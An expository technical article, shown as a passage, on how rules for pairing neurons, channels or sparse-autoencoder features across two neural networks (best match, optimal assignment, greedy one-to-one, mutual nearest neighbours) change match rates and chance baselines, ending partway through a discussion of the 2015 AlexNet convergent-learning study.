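# One-to-one assignment and many-to-one best match when pairing units across neural networks

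## The rules for pairing units, and a small example

Pairing units across neural networks means deciding which part of one trained network to compare with which part of another. Researchers do it to find out whether two networks learned the same things. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer (one filter applied across a whole image), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). If nearly every unit in network A has a close counterpart in network B, then a finding about one unit in A, such as that it responds to curved edges, probably holds for some unit in B too. If few units have counterparts, researchers have to study each network separately.

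Some pairing rules let many units of network A share one partner in network B. Others make partners exclusive, and one keeps only the pairs in which each unit is the other's closest. The rule affects the match rate, which is the share of units whose partner passes a stated test, usually a similarity threshold. It also affects the chance level, which is the match rate or mean similarity that the same rule gives for two networks with no shared structure. Two papers using different rules can therefore report different match rates for pairs of networks that are equally alike.

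### Why unit 5 has no natural counterpart

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Take a layer that computes $h = \phi(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and biases, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. The next layer reads $h$ through its own weights $V$. Now reorder the units with a permutation matrix $P$, a table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column, and reorder the columns of $V$ to fit. The output stays the same:

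$$V P^\top \phi(PWx + Pb) = V P^\top P\,\phi(Wx + b) = V\phi(Wx + b).$$

A layer of $N$ units thus has $N!$ equivalent versions. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 channels and therefore about $10^{150}$ equivalent versions. Nothing in training favours one ordering over another, so comparing unit 5 of one network with unit 5 of another is like comparing two units picked at random.

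*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which the features of a trained autoencoder are shuffled. The shuffled copy computes the same function with the same features, though its weights may look very different, so any usable comparison must count it as identical to the original. All four rules defined below do so, provided no two features of the original are duplicates. The thought experiment therefore rules out comparison by index but does not help in choosing among the four rules.

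The algebra above works for reorderings because $\phi$ acts on one unit at a time. It fails for a general rotation, which mixes units before $\phi$ is applied. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, suggest this may be why networks favour certain sets of units over rotated versions of them, and so why individual units are worth comparing.

### From two networks to one table

To pair units by likeness, a researcher needs a number for how alike two units are. The commonest choice for neurons and channels is activation correlation. Run the same inputs through both networks, record the activation $a_i$ of unit $i$ in A and the activation $b_j$ of unit $j$ in B on every input, and compute the Pearson correlation

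$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two units rise and fall together exactly. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit whose activations run ten times larger than its partner's can still score 1.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another measure. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of coefficients, $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds it as $\hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because features tend to be easier to describe than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

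Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the cosine of the angle between two columns measures how closely two features point the same way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) scales every column to length one, which reduces the cosine to a dot product. Computing it requires only the weights, so no data needs to pass through either SAE. But the cosine makes sense only if both SAEs read the same activations of the same model. The directions of SAEs on two different models are in different spaces, so researchers use activation correlation instead, as *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) did with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model.

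Each measure produces a similarity matrix $S$, with one row for each unit of A and one column for each unit of B. The pairing rules use only this matrix.

### Four rules

**Best match** pairs each unit of A with its most similar unit of B, even if other units of A already have that partner. In symbols, unit $i$ goes to the column $j$ with the largest $S_{ij}$, and the mean similarity is

$$\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} \max_{j} S_{ij}.$$

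A unit of B that is the best match for many units of A is called a hub. Other units of B may have no partner.

**Optimal assignment** makes partners exclusive and picks the pairing with the largest total similarity. When both sides have $N$ units, the total is

$$\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_{i\,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all permutations of the $N$ columns. The formula accepts any score. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) applies it to a student network trained to imitate a teacher network, with a score built from the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights.

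**Greedy one-to-one matching** finds the largest entry in the matrix, pairs the two units it corresponds to, removes both, and repeats with the remaining units. Each unit again has at most one partner, but the procedure never revises an earlier pair.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** are pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. All other units stay unpaired. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this rule on activation correlations, and define a looser version in which each unit need only be among the other's $k$ most similar; their default is $k = 1$. (A further rule, soft matching, lets a unit split its weight over several partners.)

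The literature uses these names inconsistently. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), the AlexNet study that first compared best match with a one-to-one pairing, describes best match as "row-wise greedy" because it takes the largest entry of each row without regard to the other rows. Elsewhere "greedy" usually means the exclusive procedure that takes the top pair and removes it. Readers who see "greedy matching" in a methods section therefore have to check whether a unit of B can be matched more than once. "One-to-one" is also ambiguous. Son and colleagues use "1-to-1 (bijective) matching" for the exclusive greedy procedure, while Paulo and Belrose use bijective matching for the optimal assignment.

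Li and colleagues also call best match a "semi-matching", a term with a broader meaning in graph theory. Harvey, Ladner and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Matchings for Bipartite Graphs and Load Balancing*, define a semi-matching as any choice of links that gives each left-hand vertex exactly one link. Best match is the semi-matching with the largest total weight, a version that Harvey and colleagues credit to earlier work. Their own *optimal* semi-matching avoids hubs by spreading the links as evenly as possible over the right-hand vertices. It minimizes the sum of $d(d+1)/2$ over those vertices, where $d$ is the number of links at each one. Katrenič and Semanišin (2011), in *A generalization of Hopcroft-Karp algorithm for semi-matchings and covers in bipartite graphs*, widen the term further by giving every vertex on both sides its own cap on the number of links. *Superposition disentanglement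 of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses "pairwise" matching as a synonym for semi-matching in the neural-network sense.

### The four rules on one matrix

Suppose each network has three units and the similarity matrix is this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, at 0.90 and 0.85, and A3 with B3 at 0.40. B2 has no partner. The optimal assignment is the one with the highest total among the six possible permutations. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05. Greedy one-to-one matching starts from the 0.90 entry and pairs A1 with B1. The largest of the four remaining entries is 0.40, for A3 and B3, so A2 must then go with B2 at 0.30.

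Finding mutual nearest neighbours also requires the best match in each column, which is A1 for B1, A1 for B2 and A3 for B3. The mutual pairs are therefore A1–B1 and A3–B3. A2 is left unpaired because its best match is B1, whose best match is A1.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity | Match rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.717 | 2/3 |
| Optimal assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.683 | 2/3 |
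| Greedy one-to-one | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 0.533 | 1/3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.650 (two pairs) | 1/3 |

The optimal assignment leaves out the most similar pair in the matrix, A1 and B1. Matching A1 with B2 instead lowers A1's score by 0.10, but it lets A2 match with B1, which raises A2's score by 0.55 over its greedy match. This assignment is the right choice for aligning the two networks as a whole, but not for finding A1's closest counterpart, which is B1 at 0.90 rather than B2 at 0.80.

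The optimal assignment maximises total similarity, not the number of pairs above a threshold. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.88, the optimal assignment has no matches left, while the greedy pairing still has one. If a paper pairs units by optimal assignment and reports the share of pairs above a threshold, that share may therefore be lower than the largest a one-to-one pairing could reach.

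A3 and B3 are each other's best match at a similarity of only 0.40, because every other value in their row and column is lower. Mutual matching depends only on rank within the matrix, so a pair can match however low its similarity is. Dravid and colleagues count mutual pairs without a threshold, which would make the match rate here 2/3 instead of 1/3.

Best match is the only one of the four rules whose pairs depend on which network supplies the rows, ties aside. Matching from columns to rows gives similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.70 instead of 0.717, and now A1 is the shared partner and A2 has none. Khosla and Williams consider this asymmetry a drawback of using best match as a similarity score. Readers need to know which network's units were each matched to a best partner to interpret the score, and the gap between the two directions can be far wider than 0.017 when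 one network has many near-copies of the same unit.

### Exclusive partners can only lower the rate

One relation between the rules holds for every similarity matrix. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one pairing, optimal or not. The partner $\sigma(i)$ is one of the columns in row $i$, so

$$S_{i\,\sigma(i)} \le \max_j S_{ij} \quad \text{for every unit } i.$$

A unit's assigned similarity never exceeds its best-match similarity. Averaging over units gives the same inequality for the means, which Li and colleagues note in a footnote for the sum of correlations. The inequality for single units is stronger because it also implies one for match rates. If unit $i$ passes the threshold with its assigned partner, it also passes with its best match, so the units that match under any one-to-one rule are a subset of those that match under best match. The one-to-one match rate therefore cannot be higher at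 the same threshold.

When both sides have the same number of units, the argument also applies to columns. The mean under optimal assignment therefore cannot exceed either best-match mean. In the example it is 0.683, below the best-match means of 0.717 and 0.70.

The gap between the two scores can cover almost the full range of the scale. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 units, and every unit of A correlates at 0.9 with the same unit in B and at 0.1 with the other 999. At a threshold of 0.7, every unit of A has a counterpart under best match, but only one does under a one-to-one rule. Both figures are correct. Best match measures whether B contains something like each unit of A, while a one-to-one rule measures whether B contains as many such units as A does.

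At the other extreme, no two units of A share a best match. The best matches then already form a one-to-one pairing, and the gap is zero. No permutation can have a larger total, so the optimal assignment is the same set of pairs, and the greedy procedure finds it too. These three rules therefore disagree only when units of A share a best match. Mutual nearest neighbours can still give fewer pairs, because a unit of B may be most similar to a unit of A whose own best match is a different unit of B.

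If there are no ties, greedy one-to-one matching includes every mutual pair. A mutual pair's entry is the largest in its row and column, so greedy matching selects it before any other entry in that row or column. At a given threshold, the match rates from lowest to highest are therefore mutual, greedy and best match. The optimal assignment's rate cannot exceed that of best match, but its order relative to the other two can vary, as the 0.88 threshold showed.

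If no similarity is negative, greedy matching's total is at least half the optimal total. This is because each pair in the optimal assignment is available to the greedy procedure until it picks a pair at least as similar that uses one of the same units. Each greedy pair contains two units, so it can block at most two optimal pairs. In the example, the greedy total is 1.60 and the optimal total is 2.05.

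### Computing the pairings

Finding the optimal assignment by trying all $N!$ permutations is hopeless beyond a handful of units. The standard exact method is the Hungarian algorithm. Kuhn (1955), in *The Hungarian method for the assignment problem*, posed the problem as giving $n$ persons $n$ jobs so that their summed scores are as large as possible, and named the method after the two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose ideas he used. Kuhn later reported that the posthumous papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, contain essentially the same algorithm. (Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but in its standard form that algorithm maximises the number of pairs, not their total similarity.)

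The method assigns each unit a number called a potential, $u_i$ for rows and $v_j$ for columns, chosen so that $u_i + v_j \ge S_{ij}$ for every entry. Summing these inequalities over any one-to-one pairing shows that its total similarity cannot exceed the sum of all the potentials. If a complete pairing uses only "tight" entries, where $u_i + v_j = S_{ij}$, its total equals that sum, so no other pairing can have a higher total. *Constructively Embedding Quantum Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) gives the same argument for costs instead of similarities, with the inequalities reversed.

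For the three-by-three matrix, the search starts by setting each row's potential to its largest entry, so $u = (0.90, 0.85, 0.40)$ and $v = (0, 0, 0)$. The potentials sum to 2.15, which is the best-match total. The tight entries are A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3. They contain no complete one-to-one pairing, because the only tight entries for A1 and A2 are with B1. The search therefore lowers the potentials of A1 and A2 and raises that of B1 by 0.10, the smallest change that makes a new entry, A1–B2, tight. Tight entries now form a path from A2 through B1 and A1 to the free unit B2. Reassigning along this path pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2. The potentials and the pairing now both sum to 2.05, which proves the pairing optimal.

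The potential of 0.10 on B1 equals the gap between the best-match total and the optimal total, which is how much the total drops when units can't share a partner. The example also shows why the optimal assignment treats hubs differently. Adding a constant to every entry of one column raises the total of every one-to-one pairing by that constant, so the optimal pairs stay the same. But the same constant can make that column the best match for every row.

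According to *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), the Hungarian algorithm needs on the order of $N^3$ steps to pair $N$ units on each side. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) calls the variant by Jonker and Volgenant the gold standard for exact solutions. This variant first assigns as many rows as it can with little computation, then searches for paths to assign the rest. It slows down when the first phase leaves many rows unassigned.

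Best match reads each entry once, so it takes $N^2$ steps after the similarities are computed. For an SAE with 16,384 features, the size Gerasimov and colleagues use in their main experiments, that is about 270 million steps, compared with a bound of about 4 trillion for the assignment. They give the smaller amount of computation as one reason for choosing best match.

Memory is the tighter limit when comparing very large numbers of units. Dravid and colleagues compare all the neurons of one language model with all those of another, and their largest models have about 2 million each. The full correlation matrix for two such models would have 4 trillion entries and take up 16 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Their code avoids storing it by computing the correlations one block at a time, updating each unit's list of most similar partners in the other model, and discarding the block. It then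 intersects the two models' lists to get the mutual pairs. The same pass also gives each unit's best match. This method saves only memory, since every correlation still has to be computed over all the text, about 10 million tokens (word pieces) for each pair of models.

Greedy one-to-one matching can also run in blocks, using repeated scans. After each scan, the algorithm pairs all mutual nearest neighbours and removes them, stopping when one side runs out. The optimal assignment is harder to compute in blocks because changing one unit's potential can alter which entries matter anywhere in its row or column. *Dual-guided Hierarchical Edge Localization for Large-scale Optimal Transport Across Dimensions* (2026) handles optimal transport, a family of problems that includes optimal assignment, without storing the matrix. Its method solves the problem on a short list of candidate pairs, then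 scans all pairs in blocks for any that violate the inequalities on the potentials. Each such solve needs another full scan, whereas best match and mutual nearest neighbours need only one in total.

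## What each rule reports for two unrelated networks

Every row of a similarity matrix has a largest entry, even if the two networks have nothing in common. All four rules therefore return pairs for unrelated networks, and a match rate means little without the rate the same rule gives for noise. The simplest noise to analyse is a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns whose entries are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The entries of real similarity matrices are not independent, because the units within a network are related to each other, but the independent case can be solved exactly.

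### How many partners each rule uses

With independent entries, a row's largest entry is equally likely to be in any column, whatever the other rows contain. Best match therefore pairs each of A's $n$ units with one of B's $m$ units at random. A given unit of B gets no partner with probability $(1 - 1/m)^n$. When $n = m$, this is close to $1/e$, or 37%, so best match uses about 63% of B's units.

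The number of partners per unit of B nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so 37% of B's units have exactly one partner and 26% have two or more. About 63% of A's units share their partner with at least one other unit. With 1,000 units on each side, though, the unit of B with the most partners usually has only five or six. These figures follow from the definition of best match alone, and they give a simple check on real data. If two layers have the same width and best match leaves far more than 37% of B's units without a partner, the partners are more concentrated than they would be under independent noise.

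For mutual nearest neighbours the count is just as easy to derive. An entry gives a mutual pair if it is the largest in its row and in its column, which together contain $n + m - 1$ entries. Each of these is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is $1/(n+m-1)$. Adding this up over all $nm$ entries gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mutual pairs}] = \frac{nm}{n+m-1}.$$

For $n = m = 1{,}000$, that is 500 pairs, or half the units. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) prove the same formula for a problem in game theory. Two players with identical random payoffs each pick an action, and an outcome is stable if neither player can gain by switching alone, which happens exactly when its payoff is the largest in its row and column. They also show that in large games the number of stable outcomes is nearly always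 close to its expected value.

If B is much larger than A, nearly every unit of A is in a mutual pair. With 1,000 units in A and 10,000 in B, the formula gives 909 pairs.

Two unrelated 1,000-unit layers have about 500 mutual best matches on average. Both directions use the same matrix of scores, so an entry that is the largest in its row has about a one-in-two chance of also being the largest in its column. If the two directions used unrelated scores, each of the $nm$ possible pairs would be mutual with probability $1/m \times 1/n$, giving one mutual pair on average. Mimun and colleagues get this expected count of exactly 1 for players whose payoffs are independent. Using it for the two layers would understate the number of chance matches by a factor of about 500 and make mutual matches look like much stronger evidence than they are.

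### How similar the chance pairs are

Now suppose the entries follow a standard normal distribution, so similarity is measured in standard deviations of the noise. The correlation between two unrelated units over $T$ independent inputs has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.03 with 1,000 inputs.

When B has 1,000 units, the average similarity under best match is 3.24, the expected largest value among 1,000 standard normal draws. With 1,000 inputs, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. The correlation shrinks with more inputs and grows slowly with more units in B.

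The average under optimal assignment cannot exceed 3.24, because no unit's assigned match can be more similar than its best match. A simpler one-to-one procedure gives a lower bound. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (Lifshits and Tadevosian, 2021) analyses this procedure, which gives the first row its largest entry, deletes that column, and repeats this for each row in turn until the last row gets the only column left. The paper calls the procedure greedy, although it goes through the rows in a fixed order and does not look for the most similar pair in the whole matrix. The entries that remain at each step are still independent normal draws, so the first row receives the maximum of 1,000 draws, the second the maximum of 999, and so on down to 1. The average of those expected maxima is about 2.9. The optimal assignment is at least as good, so its average lies between about 2.9 and 3.24.

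Greedy one-to-one matching narrows the range. Let $q$ be the probability that an unrelated pair is more similar than the pair the procedure has just taken. When $k$ units remain on each side, there are $k^2$ entries left, so a small increase $dq$ produces about $k^2\,dq$ new pairs. This gives $dk/dq = -k^2$, with the solution

$$k = \frac{n}{1 + nq}.$$

Converting $q$ back to a normal score and averaging over all the pairs gives about 3.05 for $n = 1{,}000$. The optimal average must therefore be between 3.05 and 3.24, within about 6% of the best-match average. Requiring exclusive partners lowers the average only slightly because a row of 1,000 independent entries has several that are nearly as large as the largest.

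Lifshits and Tadevosian prove that the optimal average and the row-by-row average both grow like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is also the leading term for best match, so the relative gap between the rules slowly vanishes as layers get wider. The leading term alone gives 3.72 at $n = 1{,}000$, well above the true values, so it is a poor substitute for computing a chance level. *On the Properties of the Maximum of a Random Assignment Process* (Moskalenko, 2025) extends the two bounds to unequal sizes. If B has $m \ge n$ units, the last row in the row-by-row procedure still has $m - n + 1$ columns available. With 1,000 units in A and 2,000 in B, the bounds are less than 0.1 apart.

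Mutual pairs look better than any of these. Each is the largest of 1,999 entries, so they average about 3.4, higher than the best-match average on the same noise. This is a selection effect, since the average leaves out the half of the units that have no mutual partner.

### Exact totals for random distances

Mathematicians have studied this question since the 1960s as the random assignment problem, usually with quantities to be minimized, such as distances. If the distances are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, exact formulas exist for three of the rules. A random pairing of $n$ units on each side has an expected total distance of $n$.

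Under best match, each row contributes the smallest of its $n$ exponential distances, which has mean $1/n$, so the expected total over all $n$ rows is exactly 1. *Notes on random optimization problems* (Wästlund, 2008) uses the same sum of row minima, for uniformly distributed distances, as a lower bound on the total distance of the optimal assignment.

The optimal total took much longer to find. In the 1980s the physicists Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi argued, with a non-rigorous method from the physics of disordered materials, that it approaches $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$ as $n$ grows. Aldous (2000), in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, proved this by studying matchings on an infinite random tree. Parisi had meanwhile conjectured an exact formula for every $n$:

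$$\mathbb{E}[\text{optimal total}] = 1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}.$$

Two groups independently proved Parisi's conjecture in 2003: Linusson and Wästlund, in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*, and Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma. Wästlund's *An Easy Proof of the ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (2009) shortened the argument to a few pages.

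For greedy one-to-one matching, the expected total is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. Jim, a Stack Exchange user, derives this in *Greedy algorithms for assignment problems*. With $k$ units left on each side, the next pair's distance exceeds the previous pair's by $1/k^2$ on average. That increase carries over to all $k$ remaining pairs, so it adds $k \cdot 1/k^2 = 1/k$ to the total. The row-by-row procedure has the same expected total, since its successive rows contribute $1/n$, $1/(n-1)$ and so on.

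Jim posted the derivation because the results of a simulation with $n = 10$ didn't match it. The formula gives 2.93 for both procedures, but both simulated totals were lower, especially the greedy one. The derivation is correct, but the code's loop stops after $n - 1$ pairs. It leaves out the last pair, which has an expected distance of 1 in the row-by-row procedure and 1.55 in the greedy one.

| Rule | Expected total distance | At $n = 1{,}000$ |
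|---|---|---|
| Best match | $1$ | 1.00 |
| Optimal assignment | $\sum 1/k^2$ | 1.64 |
| Greedy one-to-one | $\sum 1/k$ | 7.49 |
| Random pairing | $n$ | 1,000 |

The greedy total is more than four times the optimal one, whereas with normal similarities the two rules were within 6% of each other. A few bad pairs explain the difference. The formula for $k$ shows that half of the greedy pairs have distances below about $1/n$, but the last pairs are limited to the units that remain. The last pair alone has an expected distance of $1 + 1/4 + \dots + 1/n^2$, the same as the expected total of the entire optimal assignment. With normal similarities, a bad pair is only a few standard deviations worse than a good one, so a few bad pairs barely change an average over 1,000 pairs.

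Aldous also shows that, in the limit of large $n$, the optimal assignment gives a unit its best match with probability 1/2 and its $k$-th best with probability $2^{-k}$. Any pairing that differs from the optimal one for a fixed share of units has a larger average distance, by an amount that does not vanish as $n$ grows. So the optimal assignment is nearly unique even for pure noise, and near-uniqueness is no evidence that the networks share anything.

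The total also varies little from one noise matrix to the next. Wästlund bounds its variance by $\pi^2/(3n)$, so the standard deviation is below 0.06 when $n = 1{,}000$. If the entries are close to independent, one noise matrix is enough to estimate the chance level for a wide layer.

Linusson and Wästlund prove a formula for the expected optimal one-to-one total when the networks differ in size. With $n$ units in A and $m \ge n$ in B, this total is the sum of $1/((m-i)(n-j))$ over all non-negative integers $i$ and $j$ with $i + j < n$. For 1,000 and 2,000 units it comes to 0.58, against a best-match total of $n/m = 0.50$. Doubling the size of B cuts the gap between the two rules from 64% at equal sizes to 16%.

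### Hubs pull the chance levels apart

The results so far assume that the entries are independent. If the two networks share a single factor and nothing else, the entry for units $i$ and $j$ is instead a product, $S_{ij} = u_i v_j$. For example, if overall image brightness affects every unit to some degree, and the rest of each unit's activity is unrelated to anything in the other network, then the correlation between two units is the product of their correlations with brightness.

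Every unit of A with a positive $u_i$ now has the same best match, the unit of B with the largest $v_j$. Every unit with a negative $u_i$ has the unit with the most negative $v_j$ as its best match. All of A's units therefore go to one of two hubs, whatever $n$ is. Only two pairs are mutual: the units with the largest $u$ and $v$, and the units with the most negative $u$ and $v$. (This assumes that $u$ and $v$ each take both signs.)

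To compare this with independent noise, let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be standard normal, ignoring for now that correlations cannot exceed 1. The entries then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before. Under best match, a unit's similarity is $|u_i|$ times the size of the hub's $v$, so the average is about $0.80 \times 3.24 = 2.6$. The optimal assignment pairs the units in order, from largest $u$ with largest $v$ to smallest with smallest, and its average is close to 1, the mean of a squared standard normal variable. Greedy matching pairs units from both ends of the same lists inwards and gets nearly the same average.

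| Rule, $n = m = 1{,}000$ | Independent entries | Product entries |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, mean | 3.24 | 2.6 |
| Optimal assignment, mean | 3.05 to 3.24 | about 1 |
| Greedy one-to-one, mean | 3.05 | about 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, pairs | 500 | 2 |

Best match and optimal assignment have nearly equal chance levels in one matrix, but the levels differ by a factor of 2.6 in the other, even though individual entries have the same mean and standard deviation in both. A researcher therefore cannot determine the chance levels from layer size and the spread of the similarities alone.

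Much weaker patterns also create hubs. Suppose 2 is added to every entry in one column of the independent normal matrix, which with 1,000 inputs raises the correlations by only 0.06. That column's unit becomes the best match for about 120 of the 1,000 units of A, instead of one on average. Adding a constant to a whole column does not change the optimal pairs.

Research on nearest-neighbour search suggests that such patterns are common. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. They generated 10,000 random points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates and used each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They then measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. It rose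 from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates, it reached 19 in 100 dimensions. Most of the 50 real data sets they examined, including text and gene-expression data, also had right-skewed counts, and the skew tended to be larger in data with more dimensions (rank correlation 0.62).

This happens because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that a point slightly closer to the mean of the data than most others can then be the nearest neighbour of many points without being close to any of them. The paper calls such points "nuisance hubs". Hubs occur reliably enough to speed up search algorithms that move from neighbour to neighbour through a data set, according to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024).

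These studies concern neighbours within one set of points, whereas matching pairs A's units with neighbours among B's. But a similar mechanism applies to correlations. The correlation of two units is the dot product of their activation vectors, once each is centred and scaled to length one. The mean of a column is therefore the dot product of the corresponding unit of B with the average of A's vectors. The column means are all near zero if A's vectors cancel out, but if A's vectors share a direction, the units of B that point along it have higher correlations with A's units on average, and some become hubs.

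Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine similarity between normally distributed points, because such points have no preferred direction. This exception matters for sparse autoencoders because a baseline of random feature directions will lack any hubs that trained features may have. Trained neurons can be far from the independent case. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, they found only about 20 to 100 mutual pairs, whereas independent entries would have given at least 20,000. Hubs could cause such a shortfall, but the count alone does not show that they did.

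### Chance match rates at a threshold

Most studies report the share of pairs above a threshold rather than an average. If an unrelated pair passes the threshold with probability $p$, then each unit of A, with its $m$ possible partners, passes under best match with probability at most $mp$, whether or not the entries are independent. If they are independent, the probability is $1 - (1-p)^m$, which is close to $mp$ when $mp$ is small. The bound also holds for the one-to-one rules, because they never produce more passing units than best match does.

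A threshold is much less strict than it looks when each feature has many candidate partners. If the features are independent noise and only one pair in 100,000 passes the threshold, best match against a dictionary of 16,384 features still finds a passing partner for about 15% of features.

The other rules also have simple formulas when both sides have $n$ units and $n$ is large. Let $\lambda = np$ be the expected number of passing entries per row. Greedy matching has a rate of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, by the formula for $k$ above. Mutual nearest neighbours have a rate of $(1 - e^{-2\lambda})/2$, because a passing entry must also be the largest of about $2n$ entries. The rate for the optimal assignment depends on the distribution of the scores. With exponential distances, integrating Aldous's limiting density gives $1 - \lambda/(e^\lambda - 1)$.

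| $p$, with $n = 1{,}000$ | Best match | Optimal assignment (exponential distances) | Greedy one-to-one | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

At the strictest threshold, best match, greedy matching and mutual nearest neighbours have almost the same chance rate. Passing entries are so rare that each is nearly always the only one in its row and column, so units rarely compete for partners. The optimal assignment produces only about half as many passing pairs, because it leaves out some very close pairs to avoid bad ones elsewhere. At looser thresholds, the mutual rate levels off at 50% and the optimal assignment overtakes greedy matching, so even two one-to-one rules can need different baselines.

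Hubs lower the one-to-one rates much further, because a one-to-one rule can count each hub only once.

### Correcting for chance

Since exclusive partners lower both the observed rate and the chance rate, the difference between the two can move either way.

Suppose that 500 of A's 1,000 units each have a different real counterpart in B, and that B also contains a hub that passes the threshold with 40% of A's units by chance. Under best match, the 500 units with real counterparts pass, and so do 200 of the others, so the observed rate is 70%. Subtracting the chance rate of 40% leaves 30 percentage points. The optimal assignment can pair the hub with only one unit, so its observed rate is about 50% and its chance rate about 0.1%, which leaves about 50 points. The stricter rule therefore gives the higher corrected rate, which is close to the true 50% of A's units that have real counterparts.

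In another example, the network has no hubs and chance matches are negligible. 500 of A's units form 250 pairs of near-copies, and each pair corresponds to a single unit of B. Best match gives 50%, and a one-to-one rule gives 25%. Subtracting chance changes neither figure, so the corrected rate falls by half when each unit of B can have only one partner.

Part of the reversal in the hub example comes from subtraction itself. Chance matches also fall on units that have real counterparts, where they add nothing to the observed rate, so subtracting the full chance rate removes too much. Dividing the difference by the share of units that chance leaves unmatched,

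$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

gives $0.30/0.60 = 50\%$ for best match, in agreement with the one-to-one figure. The formula works here because the hub passes with 40% of the units in both groups. It would not correct the near-copies example, where the rules measure different things.

No such formula can correct a baseline computed with a different rule. On the product matrix, using best match for the data and optimal assignment for the baseline would give an average of 2.6 against a chance level of 1, although both are the same kind of noise. On the independent matrix, with a threshold that one pair in a thousand passes, using best match and a mutual-neighbour baseline would give 63% for the data and 43% for the baseline, again from noise alone. The baseline must use the same rule, direction, threshold, and numbers of units and inputs as the data.

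The baseline should also keep any hubs that could arise in the data by chance. Unlike independent random numbers, shuffling the inputs of one network keeps each unit's distribution of activations and the relations between units in the same network. But shuffling also breaks any link between the networks through a common factor such as brightness, so units that agree only on brightness will count as matching above chance. To exclude such matches, a researcher has to remove the factor from the activations first or use a baseline that keeps it, such as untrained networks that receive the same images.

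## The 2015 AlexNet study: the same units paired both ways

In 2015, Li and colleagues investigated whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same units. They trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' accuracies on the validation images ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The original AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, and in some layers each channel received input from only half of the previous layer's channels. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping among channels would come from training.

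The networks have five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels. Li and colleagues ran the whole validation set through each network and correlated each channel with every channel in the same layer of another network, treating each position in each image as a separate observation. They then paired the channels of one network, Net1, with those of a second, Net2, once by best match and once by optimal assignment.

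### What exclusive partners cost

The notebook Li and colleagues published with their code gives the mean correlation under each rule and the share of channels for which both rules give the same result. The last column, from the paper, is the share of Net1's channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5.

| Layer | Best match, mean | Optimal assignment, mean | Same result under both | No match above 0.5 |
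|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.703 | 0.663 | 73% | 17% |
| conv2 | 0.556 | 0.507 | 58% | 37% |
| conv3 | 0.478 | 0.446 | 62% | 63% |
| conv4 | 0.369 | 0.342 | 58% | 92% |
| conv5 | 0.416 | 0.385 | 64% | 75% |

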